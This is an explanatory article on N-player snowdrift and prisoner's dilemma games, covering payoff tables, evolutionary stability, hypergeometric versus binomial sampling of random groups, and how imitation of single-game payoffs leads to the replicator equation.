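# N-Player Snowdrift and Prisoner's Dilemma Games in Randomly Drawn Groups

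## The two games, from two players to N

N-player snowdrift and prisoner's dilemma games are mathematical models of cooperation in which each of N individuals in a group chooses to cooperate or defect. A cooperator bears a cost to produce a benefit that others share. A defector bears no cost but still shares the benefit. Biologists use these games to study bacteria that release enzymes their neighbours can also use, and animals that warn each other of predators. Social scientists use them to study taxes, shared pastures and other cases in which people can leave the work to others.

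Both games were originally defined for two players. In the N-player versions, groups form within a larger population of Z individuals. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which a focal player (the one whose payoff is of interest) is grouped with N−1 co-players drawn at random without replacement. The focal player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many group members cooperate. Players with higher payoffs then leave more offspring, or others imitate them, and this changes x, the share of cooperators in the population.

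### Two players

The prisoner's dilemma has had its present name longer than the snowdrift game has. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the title and the prison story to make the idea accessible to psychologists. In the version in Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the police hold two burglars separately and offer each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent partner serves three years. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves two. Confessing takes a year off a burglar's sentence whatever the partner does, but two burglars who confess each serve twice as long as two who stay silent. Staying silent is cooperation,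 and confessing is defection.

Models of cooperation replace the prison terms with a benefit b and a cost c, where b > c > 0. A cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma incurs c, and the co-player receives b.

In the snowdrift game, as Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2008) describe it in *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions*, a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers heading home in opposite directions. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road has a total cost of c. If both shovel, they split the cost equally. If only one shovels, that driver bears the whole cost and both get home. If neither shovels, both stay stuck. A cooperator therefore also benefits from its own work, unlike a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma.

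The table gives the focal player's payoff in each case, with the value for b = 4 and c = 2 in brackets.

| Focal player | Co-player | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | b − c (2) | b − c/2 (3) |
| cooperates | defects | −c (−2) | b − c (2) |
| defects | cooperates | b (4) | b (4) |
| defects | defects | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

In both games, a player earns the most by defecting against a cooperator and the second most when both players cooperate. The games differ only in the order of the two lowest payoffs. A player who cooperates against a defector earns less than a player in a pair of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, but more in the snowdrift game.

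Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, point out that when c lies between b and 2b, a driver who shovels alone makes a loss, and the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The boundary is therefore at a cost ratio γ = c/b of 1, which is also where Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, separate the two-player games. It may be hard to tell which game a real case fits, because researchers have trouble measuring payoffs, or even ranking them. Zheng and colleagues mention this difficulty as a reason to doubt that the prisoner's dilemma is the best general model of cooperation.

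One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the co-players do. Defection dominates cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because it earns c more whether the co-player cooperates or defects. Neither strategy dominates in the snowdrift game, because a driver does best to stay in the car if the other shovels and to shovel if the other stays in the car.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. The snowdrift game has three. In two of them, one driver shovels and the other does not. In the third, which is symmetric, both drivers randomise, shovelling with the same probability. The first two require the drivers to settle who shovels. Strangers from a large population cannot do that when nothing marks one of them out as the shoveller, so population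 models concentrate on the symmetric equilibrium.

Two older games, hawk-dove and chicken, share this structure. In the hawk-dove game, animals compete for a resource. Two doves share it, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two hawks fight until one of them is hurt. If the resource is worth 2 and an injury −4, a dove earns 1 against a dove and 0 against a hawk, while a hawk earns 2 against a dove and −1 on average against another hawk. If playing dove counts as cooperating, the payoffs rank as in the snowdrift game, because yielding to a hawk is better than fighting one. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, but a crash is worse. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, trace the name "chicken" to Bertrand Russell in 1959, "hawk-dove" to John Maynard Smith and George Price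 in 1973, and "snowdrift" to Robert Sugden in 1986. The only difference they see is that cooperators in the snowdrift game usually split a cost.

The symmetric equilibrium takes a few lines to work out. Suppose that a share x of a very large population cooperates and that pairs form at random. A cooperator then earns on average

x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) = b − c + xc/2,

and a defector, who gets b from a cooperator and nothing from another defector, earns xb. The two are equal when

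x* = (b − c)/(b − c/2) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2).

At γ = 0.5 this gives 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. The share of cooperators x* falls as γ rises, from 8/9 at γ = 0.2 to 1/3 at γ = 0.8. The mixture is stable. A cooperator's expected payoff exceeds a defector's by b − c − x(b − c/2), which shrinks as x grows and changes sign at x*. Each type therefore does better when it is rare, and under the replicator equation, the standard rule for how strategies spread, the population returns to x* after a disturbance.

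Maynard Smith and Price used a more general notion of stability, the evolutionarily stable strategy, when they studied animal contests. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population uses it, a small minority of mutants with any other strategy earns less and dies out. Szabó and Fáth break this down into two conditions. No mutant may do better against residents than residents do against each other. If a mutant does equally well against residents, the residents must do better against that mutant than it does against its own kind.

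Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition, because anyone who cooperates with a defector loses c. The snowdrift mixture has to meet the second. Suppose residents cooperate with probability x* and mutants with some other probability q. Against a resident, cooperating and defecting earn the same payoff, so mutants do exactly as well as residents. Against a mutant, cooperating earns (b − c/2)(x* − q) more than defecting. Residents cooperate more often than mutants by x* − q, which may be negative, so against a mutant a resident earns (b − c/2)(x* − q)² more than another mutant would. This is positive for every q other than x*, so the strategy is stable.

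In many models, individuals cannot randomise, so each player is either a cooperator or a defector. In the snowdrift game, neither strategy is then stable on its own, but a population with a share x* of cooperators is stable. Such a mixture is usually called an evolutionarily stable state.

Authors define social dilemmas differently, and the snowdrift game meets some definitions but not others. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) sets two requirements: each individual earns more by defecting no matter what the others do, and everybody is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The prisoner's dilemma meets both. The snowdrift game fails the first, because a driver who faces a defector earns more by shoveling. Archetti and Scheuring require only that the game have at least one inefficient equilibrium, one where some other outcome would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. The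 snowdrift mixture is such an equilibrium, so the game qualifies. Doebeli and Hauert also count it as a social dilemma, because a population at x* earns less than a population of cooperators would.

With b = 4 and c = 2, a third of the population defects at the mixture, and everybody earns an average of 8/3, about 2.67, against 3 under full cooperation. The whole loss comes from the one pair in nine in which nobody shovels. Any other pair earns a total of 2b − c, however they divide the work. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same b and c, each player earns 0 in a population of defectors and 2 in a population of cooperators. The broader definition is more useful for comparing the two games, because players in both earn less than they would under full cooperation, and the games differ in how much less.

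### From pairs to groups

In a larger group, the benefit becomes a public good. Nobody can keep others from using a pure public good, and one individual's use leaves no less for the rest. An alarm call comes close. The enzymes that bacteria release do not quite fit, since a cell uses up what it takes, but Archetti and Scheuring note that researchers still call such cases "public goods" games.

The standard N-player prisoner's dilemma is the linear public goods game. Every cooperator pays c into a common pot, the pot grows by a multiplication factor r, and all N members receive equal shares, whether they paid in or not. In a group with i cooperators,

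- a defector gets rci/N;
- a cooperator gets rci/N − c.

The factor r has to lie between 1 and N. If r is above 1, players in a group of cooperators earn (r − 1)c each, while players in a group of defectors earn nothing. If r is below N, a player who pays in c gets back only rc/N from its own contribution, so it loses money by paying in. Dawes describes a laboratory game with the same incentives. Each of five players either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player gets $12 if everybody gives and $8 if everybody keeps, but earns $8 more by keeping, whatever the others do.

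"Linear" means that each extra contribution adds the same amount to everyone's share. This simplifies the mathematics but is probably rare in nature. Archetti and Scheuring knew of no linear public good outside artificial experiments. The effect of an enzyme, for instance, generally levels off as its concentration rises.

The N-player snowdrift game keeps the story of the blocked road and adds more drivers. One cooperator is enough to get the job done, and if there are several they split the cost equally. In a group with i cooperators,

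- a cooperator gets b − c/i;
- a defector gets b if i is at least 1, and 0 if nobody cooperates.

Zheng and colleagues give as examples a bridge or school serving a small remote community, and a common room that somebody has to clean. Additional cooperators reduce how much each of the others has to contribute, but they do not make the bridge any better.

Here are the payoffs in a group of four, with c = 2 in both games, r = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and b = 4 in the snowdrift game.

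| Cooperators in the group | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperator | Prisoner's dilemma: defector | Snowdrift: cooperator | Snowdrift: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 3.5 | – |

To decide what to do, a player has to compare a defector's payoff in one row with a cooperator's payoff in the row for one more cooperator, because joining the cooperators adds one to their number. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player with two cooperating co-players gets 2 by defecting (the row for two cooperators) and 1 by cooperating (the row for three). Defecting gives 1 more whatever the others do. In the snowdrift game, a player gains 2 by cooperating if all co-players defect, but loses by cooperating if at least one of them cooperates.

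Writers described group dilemmas long before anyone modelled them as games. Archetti and Scheuring find the basic problem in David Hume in 1739 and, more fully, in Mancur Olson's and Garrett Hardin's work of the 1960s. They credit the N-player prisoner's dilemma to Henry Hamburger in 1973 and to *"Public" Choice and Cooperation in n-Person Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fox and Guyer, 1978). Hamburger worked out formal conditions for a dilemma among N players. *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making* (Dawes, 1974) built on those conditions and on Thomas Schelling's method of plotting the payoffs of cooperators and defectors against the number of cooperators. *Group Size and Cooperation* (Hamburger, Guyer and Fox, 1975) introduced a family of multi-person games that generalise the two-player dilemma. Fox and Guyer's 1978 paper reported an experiment in which groups of four played the game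 repeatedly.

Weesie and Franzen used the snowdrift payoff rule in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (1998), about a decade before Zheng and colleagues used it in a model they call original. Lee Dugatkin had published a model with shared costs in 1990. Weesie and Franzen started from Andreas Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma of 1985, in which one volunteer is enough but everyone who volunteers pays the full cost, and let the volunteers share it. They asked what rational players would do in a single game, and Zheng and colleagues later added an evolving population. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) varies the payoff rule by making the cost of volunteering fall exponentially with the number of volunteers.

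Hamburger also proved a result that marks a deeper difference between the two N-player games. If payoffs rise linearly with the number of cooperators, the group game is equivalent to each player playing a two-player prisoner's dilemma with each of its N−1 co-players at once. In the table, a cooperator in the group of four gives 1 to each of its three co-players, at a net cost to itself of 1, or 1/3 per co-player. Adding up the payoffs from three such two-player games gives every prisoner's dilemma payoff in the table.

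The snowdrift payoffs cannot be written as a sum of two-player games, because in such a sum each co-player who switches to cooperation raises the focal player's payoff by the same amount. A snowdrift cooperator gains 1 from the first co-player to switch, 0.33 from the second and 0.17 from the third. A defector gains 4 from the first and nothing from the others. Fontanari and Santos conclude more generally that the N-player snowdrift game cannot be described as a combination of pairwise interactions.

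## How a random group is drawn and what it pays on average

The rules of both games set each player's payoff once a group has formed. In a population, groups form at random, so two players with the same strategy can earn quite different amounts. To compare strategies, researchers average each one's payoff over all the groups a player could be drawn into.

### Drawing a group

Suppose that k of the Z individuals in a population cooperate. A single game then takes four steps:

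1. Pick a focal player.
2. Draw N−1 co-players at random from the other Z−1 individuals. Anyone already in the group stays out of the pool, so nobody can appear twice.
3. Count the cooperators among the co-players, and call this number j.
4. Read off the focal player's payoff. If the focal player cooperates, the group has j + 1 cooperators. If it defects, the group has j.

A player's average payoff depends on the probability, for each j, that exactly j of its N−1 co-players are cooperators. These probabilities can be found by counting. If C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m individuals out of n, there are C(Z−1, N−1) possible sets of co-players, all equally likely. A focal cooperator leaves k−1 cooperators and Z−k defectors in the pool, so C(k−1, j) × C(Z−k, N−1−j) of the sets contain exactly j cooperators. A focal defector leaves k cooperators and Z−k−1 defectors, so the number is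 C(k, j) × C(Z−k−1, N−1−j). Dividing by the total number of sets gives the probability of each j. These probabilities form a hypergeometric distribution.

Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, weight the payoffs by these probabilities. If P_C(i) and P_D(i) are the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector in a group with i cooperators, the average payoffs are

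f_C(k) = Σ C(k−1, j) C(Z−k, N−1−j) P_C(j+1) / C(Z−1, N−1),

f_D(k) = Σ C(k, j) C(Z−k−1, N−1−j) P_D(j) / C(Z−1, N−1),

where each sum runs from j = 0 to j = N−1. An impossible draw, such as three cooperators from a pool that holds two, counts as zero.

In a very large population, taking out a few individuals barely changes the mix of those who remain. Each co-player then cooperates with probability x = k/Z, whatever the focal player and the other co-players do. The number of cooperating co-players follows a binomial distribution, and the averages become

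f_C(x) = Σ C(N−1, j) xʲ(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ʲ P_C(j+1),

f_D(x) = Σ C(N−1, j) xʲ(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ʲ P_D(j).

A small population would give the same result if the focal player and every co-player went back into the pool before the next draw.

The binomial formulas are easier to work with and are accurate when groups are small compared with the population. Zheng and colleagues used them to derive their snowdrift results, then simulated a population of 2,000 in which players drew co-players without replacement. The simulations agreed well with the binomial results for groups of up to ten.

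Binomial sampling for infinite populations and hypergeometric sampling for finite ones do not depend on the game. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) uses both with a different payoff rule.

### Why defectors meet more cooperators

The expected number of cooperating co-players is N−1 times the share of cooperators in the pool. It is therefore

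- (N−1)(k−1)/(Z−1) for a cooperator;
- (N−1)k/(Z−1) for a defector.

A defector expects (N−1)/(Z−1) more cooperating co-players than a cooperator does, regardless of the number of cooperators, k. This difference arises even though groups are drawn at random, because a cooperator cannot be its own co-player and so draws from a pool with one fewer cooperator. Averaged over the whole population, the expected number of cooperating co-players is (N−1)k/Z, the same as under binomial sampling.

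In a population of 20 with 8 cooperators and groups of 5, each player has C(19, 4) = 3,876 possible sets of co-players. A cooperator draws co-players from the other 7 cooperators and 12 defectors, and a defector from 8 cooperators and the other 11 defectors. The table gives the probability of each number of cooperating co-players and the binomial probabilities for x = 0.4.

| Cooperating co-players | Focal cooperator | Focal defector | Binomial, either type |
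|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 39.7% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 35.8% | 39.7% | 34.6% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Expected number | 1.47 | 1.68 | 1.6 |

In the top row, a cooperator is slightly less likely to have no cooperating co-players than under binomial sampling, even though it expects fewer of them on average (1.47 against 1.6). The reason is that sampling without replacement narrows the distribution. A cooperator's first co-player defects with probability 12/19, or 63%, which is above the binomial 60%. But each defector drawn leaves fewer behind, so after three defectors the fourth co-player defects with probability 9/16, or 56%. The probability that all four co-players defect is 12.8%. At the other end of the table, the narrowing and the lower mean both reduce the probability, and a cooperator has four cooperating co-players only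 about a third as often as under binomial sampling.

With c = 2 in both games, r = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and b = 4 in the snowdrift game, these probabilities give the following average payoffs.

| Game | Sampling | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | hypergeometric | −0.02 | 1.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | binomial | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Snowdrift | hypergeometric | 3.05 | 3.66 |
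| Snowdrift | binomial | 3.08 | 3.48 |

In both games, the finite population lowers the cooperators' average payoff and raises the defectors', but the effect shrinks quickly as the population grows. With 80 cooperators in a population of 200, the gap in expected cooperating co-players falls from 0.21 to 0.02, and the chance of having no cooperating co-players is 13.0% for a cooperator and 12.5% for a defector. If the group grows to include the whole population, the gap reaches 1, because every defector has all k cooperators as co-players and every cooperator has the other k−1.

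### When the expected number is enough

Because each cooperating co-player in the linear public goods game adds the same rc/N to the focal player's payoff, the average payoff depends only on the expected number of cooperating co-players, and the long sums collapse. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) both give the result, which in the present notation is

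f_C(k) = (rc/N)[1 + (N−1)(k−1)/(Z−1)] − c,

f_D(k) = (rc/N)(N−1)k/(Z−1).

In the example, rc/N is 0.8, so a defector earns 0.8 × 1.68 = 1.35 on average. A cooperator also gets a share of its own contribution and earns 0.8 × 2.47 − 2 = −0.02.

This shortcut does not work for the snowdrift game. Suppose a player in a group of five has two cooperating co-players on average. This could mean that exactly two always cooperate, or that none cooperates half the time and all four do the other half. In the linear game, a defector averages 1.6 and a cooperator 0.4 in both cases. In the snowdrift game, a defector earns 4 in the first case but only 2 in the second, because half the time nobody clears the road. A cooperator earns 3.33 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, because it loses more by working alone than it gains by sharing the work among five players instead of three.

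For a snowdrift defector, the only thing that matters about the distribution is the chance of having no cooperating co-players. In the example this is 8.5%, so a defector averages 4 × 0.915 = 3.66. A cooperator's average depends on the whole distribution, because each additional helper reduces its share of the cost by a different amount. The sum still simplifies. If q = C(Z−k, N)/C(Z, N) is the chance that a random group contains no cooperators at all, then

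f_C(k) = b − c(1 − q)/(Nk/Z).

The fraction's numerator is the average total cost to a group's cooperators, and its denominator is the average number of cooperators in a group. In the example, q is 5.1% and the average group has two cooperators, so a cooperator pays 2 × 0.949/2 = 0.95 on average and keeps 3.05.

Other payoff rules depend on other parts of the distribution. In the basic game that Chen and colleagues study, doves share the resource equally if the group has no hawks and otherwise get nothing. A dove's average payoff is then proportional to the chance that all its co-players are doves. With 8 doves in a population of 20 and groups of 5, this chance is 0.9%. The binomial formula gives 2.6%, which makes a dove's average payoff seem almost three times as high as it is.

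*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) presents a model between these cases and the linear game, in which the multiplication factor rises or falls by a fixed amount with each additional contributor. The return from the pot is then quadratic in the number of contributors, so average payoffs depend only on the mean and variance of that number.

In a two-player game, a player has one co-player, who either cooperates or defects, so the expected number of cooperators among co-players fixes the whole distribution. Average payoffs in an infinite population are therefore linear in x, the fraction of cooperators. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) explain in *Evolutionary multiplayer games* that a third player makes these payoffs quadratic in x, since a player can now meet two cooperators (probability x²), one of each type (2x(1 − x)) or two defectors ((1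 − x)²). With N players, the polynomial can have a degree as high as N − 1, so there can be more mixtures at which both strategies earn the same.

Averaging over groups can also put cooperators ahead, even though defectors earn more in every group that contains both. Within such a group, a defector earns more than a cooperator by c in the linear game and by the cooperator's share of the cost in the snowdrift game. But if 2 of the 20 players cooperate in the snowdrift game above, cooperators average 2.21 and defectors 1.54. Defectors average less because 61% of the time a defector is in a group with no cooperators and earns nothing, whereas a cooperator's group always contains at least one cooperator, itself. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

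### Separate draws and a single split

So far, each focal player has had its own draw. In Fontanari's N-player game, every individual in the population gets a separate random set of N−1 co-players, who affect its payoff but earn nothing themselves from that game. The simulations by Zheng and colleagues work the same way, so when two players compare payoffs, each has played in a separately drawn group.

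Another method is to shuffle the whole population and cut it into Z/N groups, which requires Z to be a multiple of N. Twenty players would form four groups of five, and each player would play exactly one game. After a fair shuffle, every set of N−1 other players is equally likely to make up the rest of a player's group. The hypergeometric formulas therefore still hold, and each strategy's expected payoff is the same as with separate draws.

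Hauert and McAvoy analyse a third arrangement, in which every individual hosts one game and invites N−1 others at random. Each player takes part in N games on average, one as host and N−1 as a guest. Since any of a group's N members could have hosted it, each possible group comes up N times as often as in a single draw. This multiplies total payoffs by N but doesn't change how cooperators compare with defectors.

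A single split makes the payoffs of players in the same group rise and fall together, because they face the same composition. In the snowdrift game with 8 cooperators among 20 players, a cooperator earns more than a defector only if the defector's group has no cooperators. With separate draws, this happens in 8.5% of comparisons between a cooperator and a defector. After a split, it never happens if the two share a group, which they do with probability 4/19, and it happens 10.8% of the time if they do not. The overall figure is still 8.5%, so a player who compares itself with somebody from the whole population has the same chance of seeing a cooperator ahead as with separate draws, while a player who looks only at its own group never sees one.

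A split also makes the groups' compositions depend on each other, because cooperators who land in one group are missing from the rest. In the linear game, this keeps the population's total payoff at (r − 1)ck, however the players are arranged. In the example, the total is 16, or 0.8 per player. With separate draws, the expected average is still 0.8, but the actual average varies from round to round.

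Miękisz's *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* compares two models of two-player games. In one, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, players receive their average payoff against everyone else in the population. In the other, by Robson and Vega-Redondo, the population splits into pairs once per round, and each strategy's average payoff depends on how many mixed pairs form. This random pairing can reverse which strategy earns more in a round. In a two-player snowdrift game with b = 4, c = 2 and 8 cooperators among 20 players, cooperators have an expected payoff of 2.37 and defectors 1.68. But in about 9% of the possible pairings of the population, every cooperator is matched with a defector, and cooperators then average 2 while defectors average 2.67.

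Miękisz studies coordination games, in which each player does best by matching its partner. One strategy is efficient, meaning it gives the highest payoff if everyone adopts it. The other is risk-dominant, meaning it does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either strategy. As random changes of strategy become vanishingly rare, the risk-dominant strategy prevails in the model with average payoffs. With a single pairing, the efficient one prevails if the population is large enough. Miękisz finds that the order of the limits matters. If the rate of random changes stays fixed at a low level and players revise their strategies one at a time, the risk-dominant strategy takes over in a sufficiently large population even with a single pairing. This is because the share of mixed pairs hardly varies in a large population, so actual average payoffs stay close to expected ones.

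Playing more games per round has a similar effect. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) notes that the number of randomly chosen partners changes the variance of a player's average payoff but not its mean. *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment* (Woelfing and Traulsen, 2009) shows that if selection is weak, meaning payoffs only slightly influence who reproduces, even a single game per player leads to the same evolution as average payoffs. Under strong selection the two can differ.

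A larger effect appears when players compare themselves with the people they have just played. Hauert and Miękisz examine this for two-player games in a very large population where everyone has the same number of partners. A cooperator that competes with one of its own partners is at a disadvantage because it has just helped its competitor. In the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2, the stable share of cooperators drops from 2/3 to 4/9 if each player has four partners and competes with one of them.

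## How payoffs from single games change the population

Players can't easily observe average payoffs, although a modeller can easily calculate them. A driver, for example, knows their own payoff from this morning's snowdrift and perhaps that of a neighbour on another road. In models of imitation, players use this limited information to decide whom to copy.

### Copying a better-paid player

One step of the usual imitation dynamics runs as follows:

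1. Pick a focal player at random, and then another player, called the model.
2. Draw a fresh group for each of them and have each play one game.
3. If the model earned more, the focal player adopts the model's strategy with probability (model's payoff − focal player's payoff)/Δ.
4. Otherwise the focal player keeps its strategy.

Here Δ is the largest possible payoff difference, which keeps the probability at or below 1. For the snowdrift game, Zheng and colleagues set Δ = b, because payoffs range from 0 to b. With b = 4 and c = 2, a stranded defector who earns 0 and sees a lone shoveller earn 2 starts shovelling with probability 1/2. Players may also copy someone with the same strategy, which leaves the population unchanged. One unit of time is Z steps, so each player is the focal player once per unit on average.

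As the population grows, the share of cooperators comes to follow the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)/Δ,

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs under binomial sampling. Cooperators spread if they earn more than defectors on average and decline if they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) appears because the population can change only when the focal player and the model have different strategies. Dividing by Δ just changes the unit of time. In biology, as Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain, the same equation describes individuals who reproduce at a rate proportional to their payoff.

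It is less clear why average payoffs should govern imitation when no player ever works one out.

### Fontanari's proof

Fontanari follows a single individual through one step and adds up the probabilities of all the ways it could end the step as a cooperator. It may already cooperate and not be the focal player. It may be the focal player, meet a model, and keep cooperating. Or it may start as a defector and copy a cooperator with a higher payoff.

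Let p_u be the share of the population that cooperates and has just earned u, and q_v the share that defects and has just earned v. In a large population, the sum of all these cases gives

Δ dx/dt = Σ p_u q_v (u − v) − Σ′ p_u q_v (u − v) + Σ′ p_u q_v (u − v),

where Σ runs over all pairs of payoffs and Σ′ only over those in which the cooperator earned more. The first sum covers focal cooperators who meet a defector. It is correct when the defector earned more, but when the cooperator earned more it counts a negative chance of switching. The second sum removes this error, since a cooperator who is ahead simply stays put. The third adds the defectors who copy a better-paid cooperator. The last two sums cancel, and the restriction to better-paid models disappears from the equation.

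*Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* gets there faster for average payoffs by subtracting the flow out of a strategy from the flow into it.

That 2025 paper relies on the identity that, for any number z, the positive part of z minus the positive part of −z equals z.

The remaining sum splits into averages. The cooperators' payoffs add up to x f_C and the defectors' to (1 − x) f_D, so

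Σ p_u q_v (u − v) = (1 − x) × x f_C − x × (1 − x) f_D = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

This step requires the copying probability to be linear in the payoff difference. The average of the payoff differences equals the difference between the average payoffs, but this is not true of most other functions of them, such as their squares or signs. If the copying probability is nonlinear, the sum generally does not reduce to f_C and f_D.

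For example, the two-player snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2 has its equilibrium at x* = 2/3. Comparisons between a cooperator and a defector at that equilibrium have the following outcomes.

| Cooperator earned | Defector earned | Share of comparisons | Cooperator's lead | Share × lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4/9 | −1 | −4/9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/9 | 3 | 6/9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2/9 | −2 | −4/9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 2/9 |

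The last column adds up to zero, so switches in the two directions balance. Defectors are ahead in two thirds of the comparisons, but by only 4/3 on average, while cooperators lead by 8/3 when they are ahead.

Fontanari's derivation is the same for N players as for two, because a larger group only adds more possible values of u and v. However, the two payoffs must come from separate games. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that a similar derivation fails if players copy the opponent they have just faced, a case that belongs with non-random groups.

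Fontanari calls the proof "admittedly non-rigorous". The non-rigorous step is probably the one that replaces each individual's probabilities with population shares. The law of large numbers makes this plausible, but the proof does not establish the size of the error. According to Loginov's *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019), Karl Schlag had already shown in 1998 that proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation whether players compare single payoffs or averages. Fontanari adds a short proof that also covers N-player games.

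### The earlier proof with average payoffs

The proof that Fontanari set out to simplify is by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*. Their players compare average payoffs against the whole population, and a focal player adopts the model's strategy with probability

1/2 + (w/2)(model's payoff − focal player's payoff)/Δ,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. Players with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and a player can also copy someone who earned less. Fontanari considers both assumptions, average payoffs and copying of worse-paid players, "too restrictive and unnecessary".

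Traulsen and colleagues write an equation for how the probability of each possible number of cooperators changes from step to step, and expand it for large Z to get a deterministic drift plus random noise. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√Z, leaving the replicator equation. The method is more demanding than Fontanari's, but it also describes large finite populations. In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, both the variance and the gap between the average outcome and the equation's prediction fell in proportion to 1/Z.

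The details of copying can also matter. In the Moran process, a standard model from genetics, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. The limit is then an "adjusted" replicator equation, which divides the rate of change by the average fitness. In a single population, the division changes the speed but not the equilibria.

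Their copying rule would also work with single payoffs, because the constant 1/2 adds as many switches towards cooperation as away from it, and the rest of the rule is linear in the payoff difference. Single and average payoffs therefore give the same replicator equation under either linear rule, but different noise. Under Fontanari's rule with average payoffs, all copying would stop at x* = 2/3, where cooperators and defectors have the same average payoff. With single payoffs, a focal cooperator who meets a defector there still switches with probability 2/9, and so does a focal defector who meets a cooperator. Fontanari's own example is an N-player majority game in which everyone has the same average payoff, so the population would never change if players compared averages, but it can keep changing when they compare single payoffs.

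### Checks by simulation

Zheng and colleagues tested the link between payoffs from single games and the replicator equation well before Fontanari's proof. Their theory used average payoffs, but the players in their simulations compared the results of single games, following the four steps above.

The simulations with 2,000 players varied the cost ratio for groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and each data point was an average over 100 runs. A second set varied the group size at cost ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with 5,000 players, 10 million steps per run and 10 runs per data point. These results also agreed well with the theory.

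The shorter runs gave each player only about 50 chances to switch, but this should be enough to get close to equilibrium. Under the replicator equation for the two-player game at γ = 0.5, a small deviation from equilibrium halves in about four units of time, or four chances per player.

Other studies apply the same rule to other games. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) adds players who pay for an institution that fines defectors. It draws groups without replacement and uses the replicator equation for the large-population limit. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) extends the derivation to two populations of different sizes, citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may check on them. The smaller population evolves faster because each switch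 of strategy changes a larger share of it.

The replicator equation can mislead when the population is finite. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) studies senders who try to deceive receivers. The equation predicts endless cycles of lying and truth-telling, but in a finite population one strategy takes over in each role after a time proportional to the population's size. A stable mixture of strategies, like that in the snowdrift game, typically lasts far longer, though random extinction can end it too.

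### Copying anyone who earned more

Suppose players ignore the size of the payoff difference and always copy a model who earned more. In the N-player snowdrift game, a cooperator always earns more than 0 and less than b, so it is ahead of a defector exactly when the defector's group contains no cooperators. In a very large population this has probability (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹, and in all other cases the defector is ahead. The population then changes at the rate

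dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ − 1].

The share of cooperators, x, settles where (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ = 1/2, or x = 1 − (1/2)^(1/(N−1)). This point is stable because the bracketed term falls as x rises. The share is 50% in pairs, 29% in groups of three, 16% in groups of five and 7% in groups of ten.

The cost ratio γ no longer matters, because as long as c is less than b, changing it affects only the size of the payoff differences, not which player earns more. In the two-player game, the equilibrium share of cooperators therefore stays at 1/2 as γ rises, whereas under the replicator equation it falls. At γ = 0.5, the share of cooperators declines from 2/3 because defectors earn more in two thirds of the comparisons in the table above, and their smaller leads now count as much as the cooperators' larger ones.

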